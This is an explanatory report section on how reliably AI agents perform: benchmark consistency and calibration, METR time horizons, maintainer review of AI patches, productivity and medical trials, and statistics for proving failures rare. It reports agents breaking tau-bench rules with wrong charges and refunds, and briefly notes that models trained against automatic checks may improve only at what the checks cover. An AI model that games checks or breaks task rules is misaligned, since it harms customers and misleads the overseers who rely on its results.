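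### What the models did

The table shows four of the 15 models. GPT-5.2 is an older OpenAI model and GPT-5.5 is a newer one. Gemini 3.5 Flash had the highest average accuracy of all 15, and Claude 3 Haiku, from early 2024, had the lowest.

| Model | Benchmark | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Prompt robustness | Calibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | tau-bench | 79.5% | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
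| GPT-5.5 | GAIA | 62.8% | 0.60 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.2 | tau-bench | 60.3% | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5.2 | GAIA | 33.2% | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | tau-bench | 80.8% | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.52 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | GAIA | 79.2% | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.57 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | tau-bench | 20.5% | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | GAIA | 12.9% | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.73 |

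Consistency has improved least. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 got nearly twice as many answers right as GPT-5.2, but its outcome consistency rose only from 0.58 to 0.60. A score of 0.60 means that at least two-fifths of the questions had mixed results. According to Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, GPT-5.5 also scored 0.71 for using the same kinds of action from run to run, 0.53 for taking them in the same order, and 0.61 for stable use of resources. By the study's formula, the last score means that resource use typically varied by about half its average. A company could struggle to budget for such an agent or audit how it works.

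GPT-5.5 did better on tau-bench. Princeton University's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives an accuracy of 79.5%, which fits three runs of each of the 26 tasks (62 successes in 78 runs) but not five, since no whole number of successes in 130 runs comes to 79.5%. If there were three runs per task, the consistency score implies that GPT-5.5 had mixed results on five tasks, always solved 18 or 19, and never solved the other two or three. It therefore solved about 70% of the tasks in all three runs (pass^3) and about 90% in at least one (pass@3). The same calculation for Princeton University's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives six tasks with mixed results. The difference in outcome consistency, 0.83 for GPT-5.5 against 0.80 for GPT-5.2, is therefore due to a single task.

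Some models are consistent because they keep failing. On GAIA, Claude 3 Haiku's outcomes were as consistent as Gemini 3.5 Flash's, but it was only about a sixth as accurate. Rabanser and colleagues found that small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. They suggest that large models vary more because they have more ways to solve a task. That may be right, but a weak model's outcomes also vary little on tasks far beyond its ability, because it fails almost every time.

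Most of the agents coped well with technical faults. Averaged over both benchmarks, 11 of the 15 kept at least 97% of their accuracy when tools failed, but only two kept at least 95% when the instructions were reworded. The researchers call this counterintuitive. A plausible explanation is that an agent can see an error message and try again, but gets no such signal when it misreads a request. Some of the lost accuracy may also be due to GPT-4o's paraphrases, if they sometimes changed the meaning.

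Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models. Claude 3 Haiku succeeded on about a fifth of the tau-bench tasks. Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports a calibration of 0.33, which means that the model's stated confidence missed its success rate by an average of 67 percentage points. For GPT-5.5, the gap was 11 points. Discrimination has improved less consistently. GPT-5.5 scored higher on it than GPT-5.2 on tau-bench but slightly lower on GAIA.

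High accuracy can inflate a model's calibration score. An agent that claimed complete certainty every time would get a calibration score and a Brier score exactly equal to its accuracy. Gemini 3.5 Flash comes close to this. On GAIA, its accuracy was 79.2%, its calibration 0.79 and its Brier score 0.80. Its discrimination on both benchmarks was barely better than guessing, so its respectable predictability score mostly reflects its accuracy. A company that had staff review only the low-confidence answers would catch few of the model's mistakes.

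The newest models broke fewer rules than the older ones. On tau-bench, the language model used as a judge found a violation in 64% of Claude 3 Haiku's cases but in only 6% of GPT-5.5's and 5% of GPT-5.2's. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common kind. Rabanser and colleagues describe most violations as low to moderate in severity, but the tau-bench scores look worse. GPT-5.5's harm score of 0.40 corresponds to an average severity weight of 0.60, which is between medium and high. Both descriptions are uncertain, because that average covers only about five violations and the judge can make mistakes.

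The study also used only one scaffold per benchmark, and a different one could change the results considerably. It set the temperature to zero, which removes one source of variation, so agents may be less consistent in products that use a higher setting. The general finding on consistency doesn't depend on small differences, because GPT-5.5 had mixed results on GAIA far too often for these limitations to explain. Rankings of models with similar scores are much less reliable, especially on tau-bench, where the study used only 26 tasks. GPT-6 Astra is newer than any model in the study and may be more consistent.

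### What a higher success rate costs

METR's work uses a more intuitive unit, task length, to show how much capability drops when more reliability is required. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on a range of tasks and had AI agents attempt the same tasks. For each agent, they fitted a curve that predicts its chance of success from the time a task takes a person. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance falls to 50%. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can manage rather than its working time, which is usually several times shorter than a person's.

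METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which is always shorter. In December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Five months later, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a 50% horizon of around 16 hours. METR considers its current tasks unreliable beyond that point. In November 2026, Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reproduced the 80% chart, which ends with the same model at 4 hours. The higher figures circulating for newer models are extrapolated from other benchmarks.

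These values are very uncertain. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, the journalist Timothy Lee (2026) points out that METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, which left few tasks that could show the limit of its ability.

Four successes in five is still a low standard for unattended work. METR gives no 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could distort the answer. A rough calculation shows what might be at stake. If Mythos Preview's horizons are 16 hours and 4 hours, and its curve is logistic in the logarithm of task length, then its chance of success on a task of t hours is:

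P = 1 / (1 + t/16)

This gives a horizon of about 50 minutes at 95% success and 10 minutes at 99%. These numbers only illustrate how quickly a long horizon can shrink as the required success rate rises, because no one has tested whether the curve holds at rates this high.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues more broadly, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, that a chart with a 50% bar doesn't address reliable performance at all. That criticism is fair to the headline number but less fair to METR, which publishes both horizons. Another weakness, which METR admits and Witkin highlights in *Against the METR graph*, is that very few of METR's tasks penalize mistakes. An agent that breaks something and then repairs it can still pass, although on a live database the repair might come too late.

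### Does reliability come with capability?

One could argue that reliability needs no separate measurement because a capable enough model will be reliable anyway. A model that gets everything right is always consistent, and the formula for outcome consistency sets a minimum for models that make mistakes. An agent with average accuracy a must score at least (2a − 1)², which is 0.64 at 90% accuracy, 0.81 at 95% and 0.96 at 99%.

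METR's evidence supports the argument to some extent. Kwa and colleagues attribute the growth in time horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. The 50% and 80% horizons have also grown at similar rates, and METR expects the same at higher success rates. If so, requiring more reliability only delays the point at which models can do tasks of a given length. If the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, it would reach the current 50% horizon after two doublings, and horizons have been doubling every few months.

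Across the 15 agents on Princeton's tracker, accuracy and overall reliability have a correlation of about 0.92. Most of this comes from predictability, which correlates with accuracy at 0.93, partly because confident models get better scores simply by being right more often. Consistency has a correlation with accuracy of only about 0.54. Rabanser and colleagues call their metrics independent of raw accuracy, which is too strong for the Brier score, but the weaker correlation for consistency supports their main point.

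They reply that the objection holds only near perfect accuracy, and that models with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways. On GAIA, for example, GPT-5.2 scored 33.2% and another agent 34.4%, but when tools failed, GPT-5.2 kept only 62% of its accuracy while the other agent kept all of it.

They also expect models to stay far from perfect because researchers will keep designing harder benchmarks. This part of the reply is less convincing, because harder benchmarks don't make an airline's refund requests any harder, and a model with more than enough capability for that job may well become dependable at it. GPT-5.5 was both more capable than GPT-5.2 and more reliable on tau-bench, where its overall reliability was 0.89, against 0.81 for GPT-5.2. But people give better models more difficult work, where success is again uncertain, and check less of it.

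How much reliability a company needs therefore depends on who sees the result before it takes effect. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest can be useful as an assistant whose output a person reviews, but unacceptable when it acts alone. They suggest that companies require minimum scores for consistency and safety before moving an agent from a pilot to live use. Such a threshold can screen out an erratic agent, but a disastrous mistake that an agent makes once in 10,000 tasks would probably never occur in a test of this size.

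## Do test results hold when people use the model for real work?

Models usually help less in real work than their test results suggest, and sometimes not at all, although a well-designed product can preserve much of the benefit. A benchmark gives the model a complete description of each task and often uses a program to mark the answers. At work, someone has to explain the job to the model, interpret its output and persuade a colleague or customer to accept it. The best evidence on this gap comes from software and medicine, where researchers have compared test scores with expert judgments or the results of ordinary users.

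### Would a project accept the patch?

SWE-bench Verified grades code with automated tests, but a project's maintainers also care whether the code is readable and follows the project's conventions. In March 2026, METR published a study of how often maintainers would accept patches that pass the tests. METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's twelve projects (two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest). They reviewed 296 AI-written patches covering 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues. The patches came from GPT-5 and four Anthropic models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

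The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They either accepted it or requested changes, and gave their main reason. For the main analysis, METR sent them only patches that had passed the tests and counted all the others as rejected. This could have understated the models' performance, because good code sometimes fails tests. But when maintainers looked at failed patches for 27 issues, they found a valid patch for only one of those issues.

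Maintainers can also be wrong, or just fussy. METR therefore had them review 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had merged years before. They accepted only 68%. To allow for this, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by the human one:

adjusted rate = raw rate / 0.68

A model with a raw rate of 34% gets an adjusted rate of 50%. The automated scores need no adjustment because all the human patches pass the tests.

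The automated score exceeded the maintainers' acceptance rate by an average of 34.9 percentage points before the adjustment and 24.2 after it. The adjustment divides the acceptance rate by 0.68, which raises it by about 47%. That increase must equal the 10.7 points by which the gap shrank, so the average acceptance rate was about 23% before the adjustment and 33% after it, and the average automated score was about 58%. On these figures, maintainers would have accepted about 39% of the patches that passed the tests, or 58% after the adjustment. In its own summary, METR says that roughly half would not have been merged.

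The adjustment is based on only 47 patches. Sampling error alone means the human acceptance rate could be anywhere from 55% to 81%, and the adjusted gap anywhere from about 16 to 30 points, which is large even at the low end. METR's published margins don't include this uncertainty. The method also assumes that maintainers reject good AI patches as often as good human ones, which may not hold if they recognised old patches from their own project or guessed from the style that a model had written the code.

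Some of the rejected patches were just untidy, while others broke unrelated code or did not fix the reported fault, which the tests should have caught. Newer Anthropic models made fewer serious mistakes, so a larger share of their rejections were for code quality. METR also converted the results into time horizons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes based on test results and about 8 minutes based on maintainers' decisions, though both figures are rough because most SWE-bench tasks are short.

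METR does not claim that the models were unable to satisfy maintainers, since better prompts and more elicitation might have fixed many of the problems. It also does not claim to have compared models with people on equal terms, because each model had one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their work after feedback. It still considers benchmarks useful for comparing models. The maintainers' acceptance rate seemed to be rising 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automated score, but METR treats this as weak evidence. The difference was no longer significant when METR included only models that had led the field at their release. Newer models have since replaced all five, so the 24-point gap describes the agents of 2024 and 2025 and may well be smaller today.

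### Did AI save developers time?

A patch that needs repairs can still save its user time. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial at METR that tested whether AI does save time. Sixteen developers worked on 246 tasks, of about two hours each, from large open-source projects they had contributed to for five years on average. Developers described every task in advance, and a simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI for it. Otherwise, developers with AI might have split a job into smaller pieces or written longer code, and so appeared more productive. When they could use AI, most worked in Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in agent, using Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

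Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. Outside experts in economics had predicted a saving of 39%, and those in machine learning had predicted 38%. Developers' belief that a tool saves time is therefore poor evidence that it does, even after they have used it for weeks.

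Becker and colleagues do not conclude that AI slows down programmers in general. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards, and the developers' long experience left an assistant less to contribute. Fewer than half of the developers had used Cursor before. The choice of tasks may also have affected the result. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, one participant recalls holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI, and large open-ended ones on which AI might have saved more time.

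The slowdown was puzzling because Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% time horizon of about an hour, and many of the tasks in the trial were about that long. In its *Research Update*, METR tried to reconcile the two results by testing an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from two of the projects in the trial. The agent passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time (±19 percentage points). People had needed 1.3 hours per task on average, so this success rate is close to what the time horizon would predict, and the tasks were not unusually hard for the model.

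METR then reviewed 15 of the agent's patches by hand, and none was fit to merge as it stood. Four had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar faults, and one had a mistake in its core function. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes to repair a patch that had passed, and 42 minutes on average across all 15.

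These estimates explain why code that passes the tests can still need work, but they don't fully explain the slowdown. A developer who spends 42 minutes on repairs instead of 78 minutes writing the code from scratch still saves time, unless writing instructions, waiting for the agent and reading unfamiliar code take more than the 36-minute difference. Those tasks may well have taken that long, but this comparison did not measure them. METR calls its repair-time estimates very rough, and they did not come from the projects' own maintainers.

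### Measurements with newer tools

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that AI now appeared to save time. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten developers returning from the first trial (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the 47 new recruits (15% less to 9% more), so neither result rules out a slowdown.

METR considers these data unreliable, mainly because many developers refused to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they were withholding tasks they did not want to do without it. One said they avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. One participant finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Others had trouble estimating how long tasks took because they did something else while the agent worked. Lower pay, $50 an hour instead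 of $150, probably also discouraged some people from taking part. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI helps most, and METR thinks its estimates probably understate the benefit. The 19% slowdown is not a finding about current tools.

Surveys are easier to run, but they depend on the kind of self-assessment that failed in the first trial. In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers about their gains from AI. Respondents reported a median of three times the speed but only 1.4 to 2 times the value, depending on how the question about value was worded. Speed and value can differ because people use AI for jobs that would otherwise not have been worth doing, such as building an elaborate dashboard for a small dataset. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect published work from two of them and was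 confident that both had overstated their gains.

The largest self-reported gains come from inside an AI company. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes METR's investigation at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026. Staff with access to the most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Over the previous year, scores on Anthropic's combined index of benchmarks had grown at 1.9 times their earlier rate. The two figures are compatible, since staff had the newest models for only part of that year and research also depends on computing power. But it would be misleading to read a personal estimate as the speed-up of a whole organisation. Outsiders can't trace how the staff's productivity gains led to the faster growth in scores because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration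 at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents finish real research tasks at the company without help. Success on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. Agents succeeded at 79% of the jobs that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. By contrast, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of around 16 hours on METR's benchmark tasks. The comparison is loose because the models and methods differ, but it fits the pattern of the older studies, in which tasks at work were harder to complete than benchmark tasks of the same length.

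### Does a better score mean more finished work?

Most buyers already use AI and want to know whether a higher-scoring model would help them more. An interruption in access to one model in 2026 made it possible to study this with the same people and projects throughout. On June 12, three days after the release of Claude Fable 5, a US export-control directive cut off all customers' access to it until July 1. During that time, most of its users went back to Claude Opus 4.8, which had scored 10.8 points lower on SWE-bench Pro.

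*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) tracked the public pull requests (proposed code changes) of 297 developers who had used Fable 5 and a control group of 8,908 who had worked with Opus 4.8 but never with Fable 5. Hua measured how much the first group's results changed when it lost and regained Fable 5, then subtracted the control group's change over the same days. This removes the effect of anything that changed both groups' results alike, such as a public holiday.

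Access to Fable 5 raised the share of pull requests merged within a week by 1.4 percentage points (interval −1.4 to +4.3). Hua also examined five ordinary upgrades from one Claude model to the next, where the merge rate fell by 0.9 points (interval −1.9 to +0.2). Across six upgrades, developers who switched merged 2.4% more pull requests a week than those who did not, but the difference could easily have been chance.

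The title is stronger than these results can support. Before Fable 5 appeared, its future users were already getting about 93% of their pull requests merged, so the rate could rise by only about 7 points. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, 95% had been merged by the person who opened them, so most merges did not reflect anyone else's judgement. Many users also did not return to Fable 5 for most of their work. For a pull request that used the model, Hua estimates a gain of 2.7 points, with an interval from −2.6 to +8.0. The top of that interval is above the 7 points available, so the data hardly limit how much the model could have helped. The weekly count has no such ceiling, but it gives a ten-minute change the same weight as a difficult one and does not record how long either took.

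Hua suggests that developers mostly give agents jobs that the older model could already do. That would explain both the high merge rates and the different result of a small experiment with a harder task. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to speed up a program that trains a model. METR randomly gave them either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the other group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot used a single task with a clear measure of success, so it can't show how much the newer model would help with an average week's work. But together the two studies suggest that a higher score matters most to people whose work is near the limit of what their current model can do.

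### Medical advice to the public

In medicine, the gap between a model's test scores and its results with users can be much larger. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports an Oxford trial with 1,298 adults in the UK, led by Andrew Bean, who also led the review of benchmark papers. Each participant received one or two of ten scenarios written by doctors. In one, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema. Participants had to choose among five courses of action, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they had considered. Three doctors agreed on the best action for each scenario, and four others drew up the lists of relevant conditions.

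The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, and mostly relied on internet searches or their own knowledge. Each group produced 600 answers. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models, and ran a version in which another language model simulated the patient.

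| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the best action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| People without the models | Just under half | About the same as people with the models |

People using a chatbot were less likely to name a relevant condition than the control group, whose odds of doing so were 1.76 times as high. The two groups did not differ significantly in their choice of action. Even alone, the models chose the best action only a little more than half the time, so perfect communication with users would not have made them safe advisers. But it would have helped users a great deal in identifying the condition.

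Information was lost in both directions between users and models. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of their conversations with people, compared with 91% to 99% when they received the full scenario. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the transcripts and found that in 16 of them, the user's first message left out details the model needed. The user added symptoms later in only seven of those 16.

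The larger drop in accuracy came after the model had answered. A relevant condition appeared in about two-thirds of the conversations but in only about a third of users' final answers. The models offered an average of 2.2 possible conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were correct. Users chose among them barely better than chance, since 39% of the conditions in their final answers were correct. The models' replies were also inconsistent. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain to a chatbot in very similar words, but one was correctly advised to seek emergency care, while the other was advised to lie down in a dark room.

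Benchmark questions and simulated patients, the usual substitutes for a trial with people, would not have predicted these results. The team picked 236 questions on the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions for a scenario while fewer than 20% of its users got that scenario right. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, the simulated patients chose the right action either every time or never, whereas real people's answers varied. For naming conditions, the simulated scores had no relationship with the human ones. This is probably because a language model playing a patient describes the symptoms clearly and recognises good advice, so it lacks the weaknesses that the test needs to reproduce.

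The participants were not ill, and people in real pain might describe their symptoms either more or less carefully. The data are also from August to October 2024, and all three models have long been superseded. Newer models are more accurate and may ask better questions. Bean and colleagues accept that newer models would probably do better on medical benchmarks but doubt that this would automatically help users. Only another trial with people could settle that. The finding least likely to become outdated is that an exam without user conversations can't measure how well those conversations go.

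### Advice to clinicians

GPT-4o was also the model behind AI Consult, a tool that Penda Health and OpenAI developed for Penda's primary-care clinics in Nairobi. In 2025 they reported on 39,849 patient visits at 15 clinics, comparing clinicians who had the tool with colleagues who did not. Independent physicians reviewed a sample of the records and found that clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

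The tool avoids both losses seen in the Oxford trial. It reads the clinician's notes in the background during the visit, so nobody has to decide what to tell it. It interrupts only when it detects a possible problem, with a warning graded by seriousness. The clinician, who has examined the patient and knows which details matter, then decides whether the warning makes sense. Penda also coached its staff to use the tool, and they became more attentive to its warnings as the study went on.

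This evidence is limited because both organisations had an interest in a good result and the main measure was errors in the records, not patients' health. The share of patients who reported feeling better afterwards did not differ significantly between the two groups, and a 16% reduction leaves most errors in place. Still, the contrast with the Oxford trial is hard to explain by the model's medical knowledge, because both studies used GPT-4o. The model made little difference to people who had to question it themselves, but it helped professionals when software supplied the context and controlled when it responded.

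### Why human use changes the result

An automated grader scores only what it can check. A unit test can show that a function returns the right number, but not that its documentation is clear. METR points out that this problem could get worse if developers train models against automatic checks, because the models would improve fastest at whatever the checks cover. Using language models to judge the rest might reduce the problem if they judge well.

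Benchmark tasks also come with unusually good instructions. Both projects in METR's reconciliation study discuss their work in public, so an agent could in principle find everything it needed. In an ordinary company, many of the requirements may be unwritten. The problem is worse when a patient uses a chatbot, because the model depends entirely on what the patient tells it, and the patient doesn't know which symptoms are important. Doctors deal with this by asking questions, which a multiple-choice exam doesn't require a model to do.

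Most benchmarks allow a model only one attempt, which can make it look less useful than it is. In real work, a user can remind an agent to add documentation in a few seconds. But someone first has to notice that it is missing, and every one of the 15 patches that METR reviewed had at least three of the five kinds of fault it looked for. Finding and fixing these faults may also fall to someone other than the person who saved time. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied 718 companies as they adopted coding assistants and agents. Both made coding more productive, but the companies' output did not rise to match. After the companies adopted agents, reviews took longer and reviewers sent back a larger share of the changes.

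People also misjudge the advice they get. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and worse than the AI did alone. Companies often accept an unreliable model because a person will check its output. That is reasonable only if they have tested whether the person catches the model's mistakes without also rejecting its correct answers.

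A company can run such a test on its own work. Like Becker and colleagues, it should define the tasks before deciding who gets which tool, then count all the time until a colleague accepts the result, including repairs and review. METR's second trial suggests that employees will hold back the tasks best suited to AI if they might have to do them without it. Randomly assigning each task to the current model or its proposed replacement, as in METR's pilot, avoids this problem. It also helps the company decide whether to switch models, which is the decision most buyers now face.

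## How much use does it take to show that failures are rare?

A company can compare two models fairly on a few hundred of its own tasks, but a trial of that size will probably miss rare disasters. An agent that destroys a database once in 10,000 sessions has about a 5% chance of doing so during 500 test sessions. If customers ran a million sessions a day, it would destroy about 100 databases a day.

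### The rule of three

If a system fails with probability p on each use, and the uses are independent, the chance of n uses without a failure is (1 − p)^n. A clean record never rules out failures altogether, but it does make high failure rates implausible. The usual cut-off is the rate at which such a clean record would turn up only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

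When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at that rate, with a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.6% | 6,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
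| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1 |

The bound is an upper limit, so the actual failure rate may be much lower. A system that passes 500 tests may fail once in a million uses or never, but the tests aren't enough to distinguish it from one that fails once in 200. Higher confidence requires more trials, since the 99% bound is 4.6/n. More trials are also needed if any of them fail. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 trials if none fails, 47,000 if one does and 63,000 if two do.

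Few tests of language models are close to this size. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note that test sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. A thousand queries without a failure give an upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate, which still allows three million failures per billion queries.

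### When a clean record counts for less

The rule of three holds only if the trials are independent, the system stays the same, and the tests resemble real use. AI products often break all three conditions.

If 500 tests consist of 50 scenarios run ten times each, and the model always behaves the same way in a given scenario, the repeats add no information and the bound is 3/50, or 6%, instead of 0.6%. Repeated runs are useful for measuring consistency, but they don't replace a wider range of scenarios. Failures can also have a common cause, such as a faulty tool that every session relies on. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), which derives risk bounds for agents from failure-free records, lists hidden shared causes among the things that can invalidate its method.

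Model updates are a more serious problem because a clean record collected on one version may not apply to the next. A company that monitors 100 sessions a day and changes models every two months collects about 6,000 sessions per version. Even if none of them fails, they can't show that the current version's failure rate is below 1 in 2,000. Much of the earlier evidence probably still applies after a small update, but the session count alone can't show how much. Changes to the scaffold, the tools or the agent's permissions cause the same problem, even when the model's name stays the same.

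The mix of tasks can change too. *Bellman Language Models* (2026) applies the rule of three to agents' conversations with customers to decide when to stop collecting data. If 150 conversations in a row contain no new kind of decision, fewer than 2% of future ones should contain one. But when customers start asking for different things, the count restarts from zero. Attackers change the mix deliberately, by looking for inputs that make a system fail and then repeating them.

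Testers can also overestimate reliability by restarting the count after every failure and stopping at the first long run without one. If the test ends at the first clean run of 500 uses, a system that fails once in 100 uses will pass after about 15,000 uses on average. The clean run seems to show a failure rate of at most 0.6%, but the true rate is 1%. To avoid this error, testers have to fix the number of trials in advance, count all the failures, or use a method that allows for repeated checking.

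### Getting more out of each test

Jones and colleagues tried to forecast rare failures from far fewer queries than the rule of three requires. They did not just record whether the model failed on each query. They also estimated the probability, p, that it would give a harmful answer, which could be tiny but was often above zero. They converted each probability to a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample tend towards one of three types of distribution. The researchers assumed that the scores follow the Gumbel type, where the highest score rises in roughly a straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries. They fitted this line to the ten highest scores in a small test set and extended it to the number of queries expected after release.

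They checked the method on questions designed to obtain instructions for making dangerous substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the most dangerous of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. The share was 72% across all the set-ups, some of which used test sets of only 100 queries. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. The method is therefore better for warning a developer that a failure is likely to appear than for certifying that it won't. It also works only if the developer knows which behaviour to look for.

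*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) addresses failures that nobody has thought of. Developers can fix the kinds of failure they find in testing, so the remaining question is how likely the next session is to produce a new kind. Ecologists face the same problem when they estimate the chance that the next animal they see will belong to a species they have not yet recorded.

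The method works like a betting game. For each possible probability u, a gambler starts with $1 and bets that the chance of a new kind of failure is below u. In the simplest version, the gambler's money is multiplied by 1 + u after each session without a new kind of failure, and by u after each session with one. As long as the true chance is u or higher, the odds don't favour the gambler, who has at most a 1 in 20 chance of reaching $20. A tester who sees the money reach $20 can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that the chance is now below u, however often they have checked. If no new kind of failure occurs, this takes n sessions, where (1 + u)^n = 20, so n ≈ 3/u, which is the rule of three again. The full method spreads the money over many sizes of bet and many starting points, so it usually needs more sessions.

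Li and colleagues tried the method on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents. A language model identified and described the failures, and software sorted the descriptions into 538 kinds. The chance that the next session would contain a new kind of failure started at around 15% and fell slowly. Certifying that this chance was below 10% took about 3,045 sessions on average. That is a low standard, because up to one session in ten could still go wrong in a new way. The number of sessions needed also depends on how finely the researchers divided the failures. With broader categories, new kinds would have stopped appearing sooner. The method also counts a harmless lapse the same as a catastrophe. Li and colleagues acknowledge that no amount of sampling can limit the expected harm if an extremely rare event could do unlimited damage.

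### How many miles prove that a car is safe?

Automated driving has the best public data on rare failures in an AI system. In *Driving to Safety* (RAND Corporation, 2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they are safe. US crashes were killing 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars were no worse, a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles (3 divided by that rate) without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

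Kalra and Paddock also considered fleets with some fatal crashes. Measuring a death rate to within 20% takes about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. If the cars were 20% safer than people, a study would need 11 billion miles, or about 500 years of driving by the same fleet, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Less serious events are more common, so testing for them takes much less driving. The human rate of reported injuries was 77 per 100 million miles, and a fleet could show that it matches that rate by driving 3.9 million miles without an injury.

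*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that estimates in the billions of miles use a normal approximation, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes. This doesn't affect the estimate of 275 million miles, which uses the binomial distribution. It also makes little difference to the estimate of 11 billion miles, because a fleet that was 20% safer would have about 99 fatal crashes over that distance, enough for the approximation to work well.

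Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" before release. They were right about the timing, as companies accumulated the necessary mileage only by putting the cars into service. Waymo, the largest operator of driverless taxis in the United States, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. Waymo (2026) had reported about 220 million through March, so its fleet drove more than twice as far in three months as the imaginary 100 cars would in a year.

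### Counts without a denominator

Long before anyone had that much mileage, journalists and investors used public reports to compare companies. California required companies testing automated cars on its roads to report their mileage and their disengagements, the times when the system stopped driving or a person took over. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) explains why these reports can't rank the companies by safety. Each company chose its own roads, vehicles and testing strategy, and the reports left out simulation, private roads and some work in other states. A company could lower its disengagement rate by driving on easier streets, or by telling its safety drivers to intervene later, which could make the tests more dangerous. The California authorities describe the reports as records of individual companies' activity, not as comparisons between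 companies.

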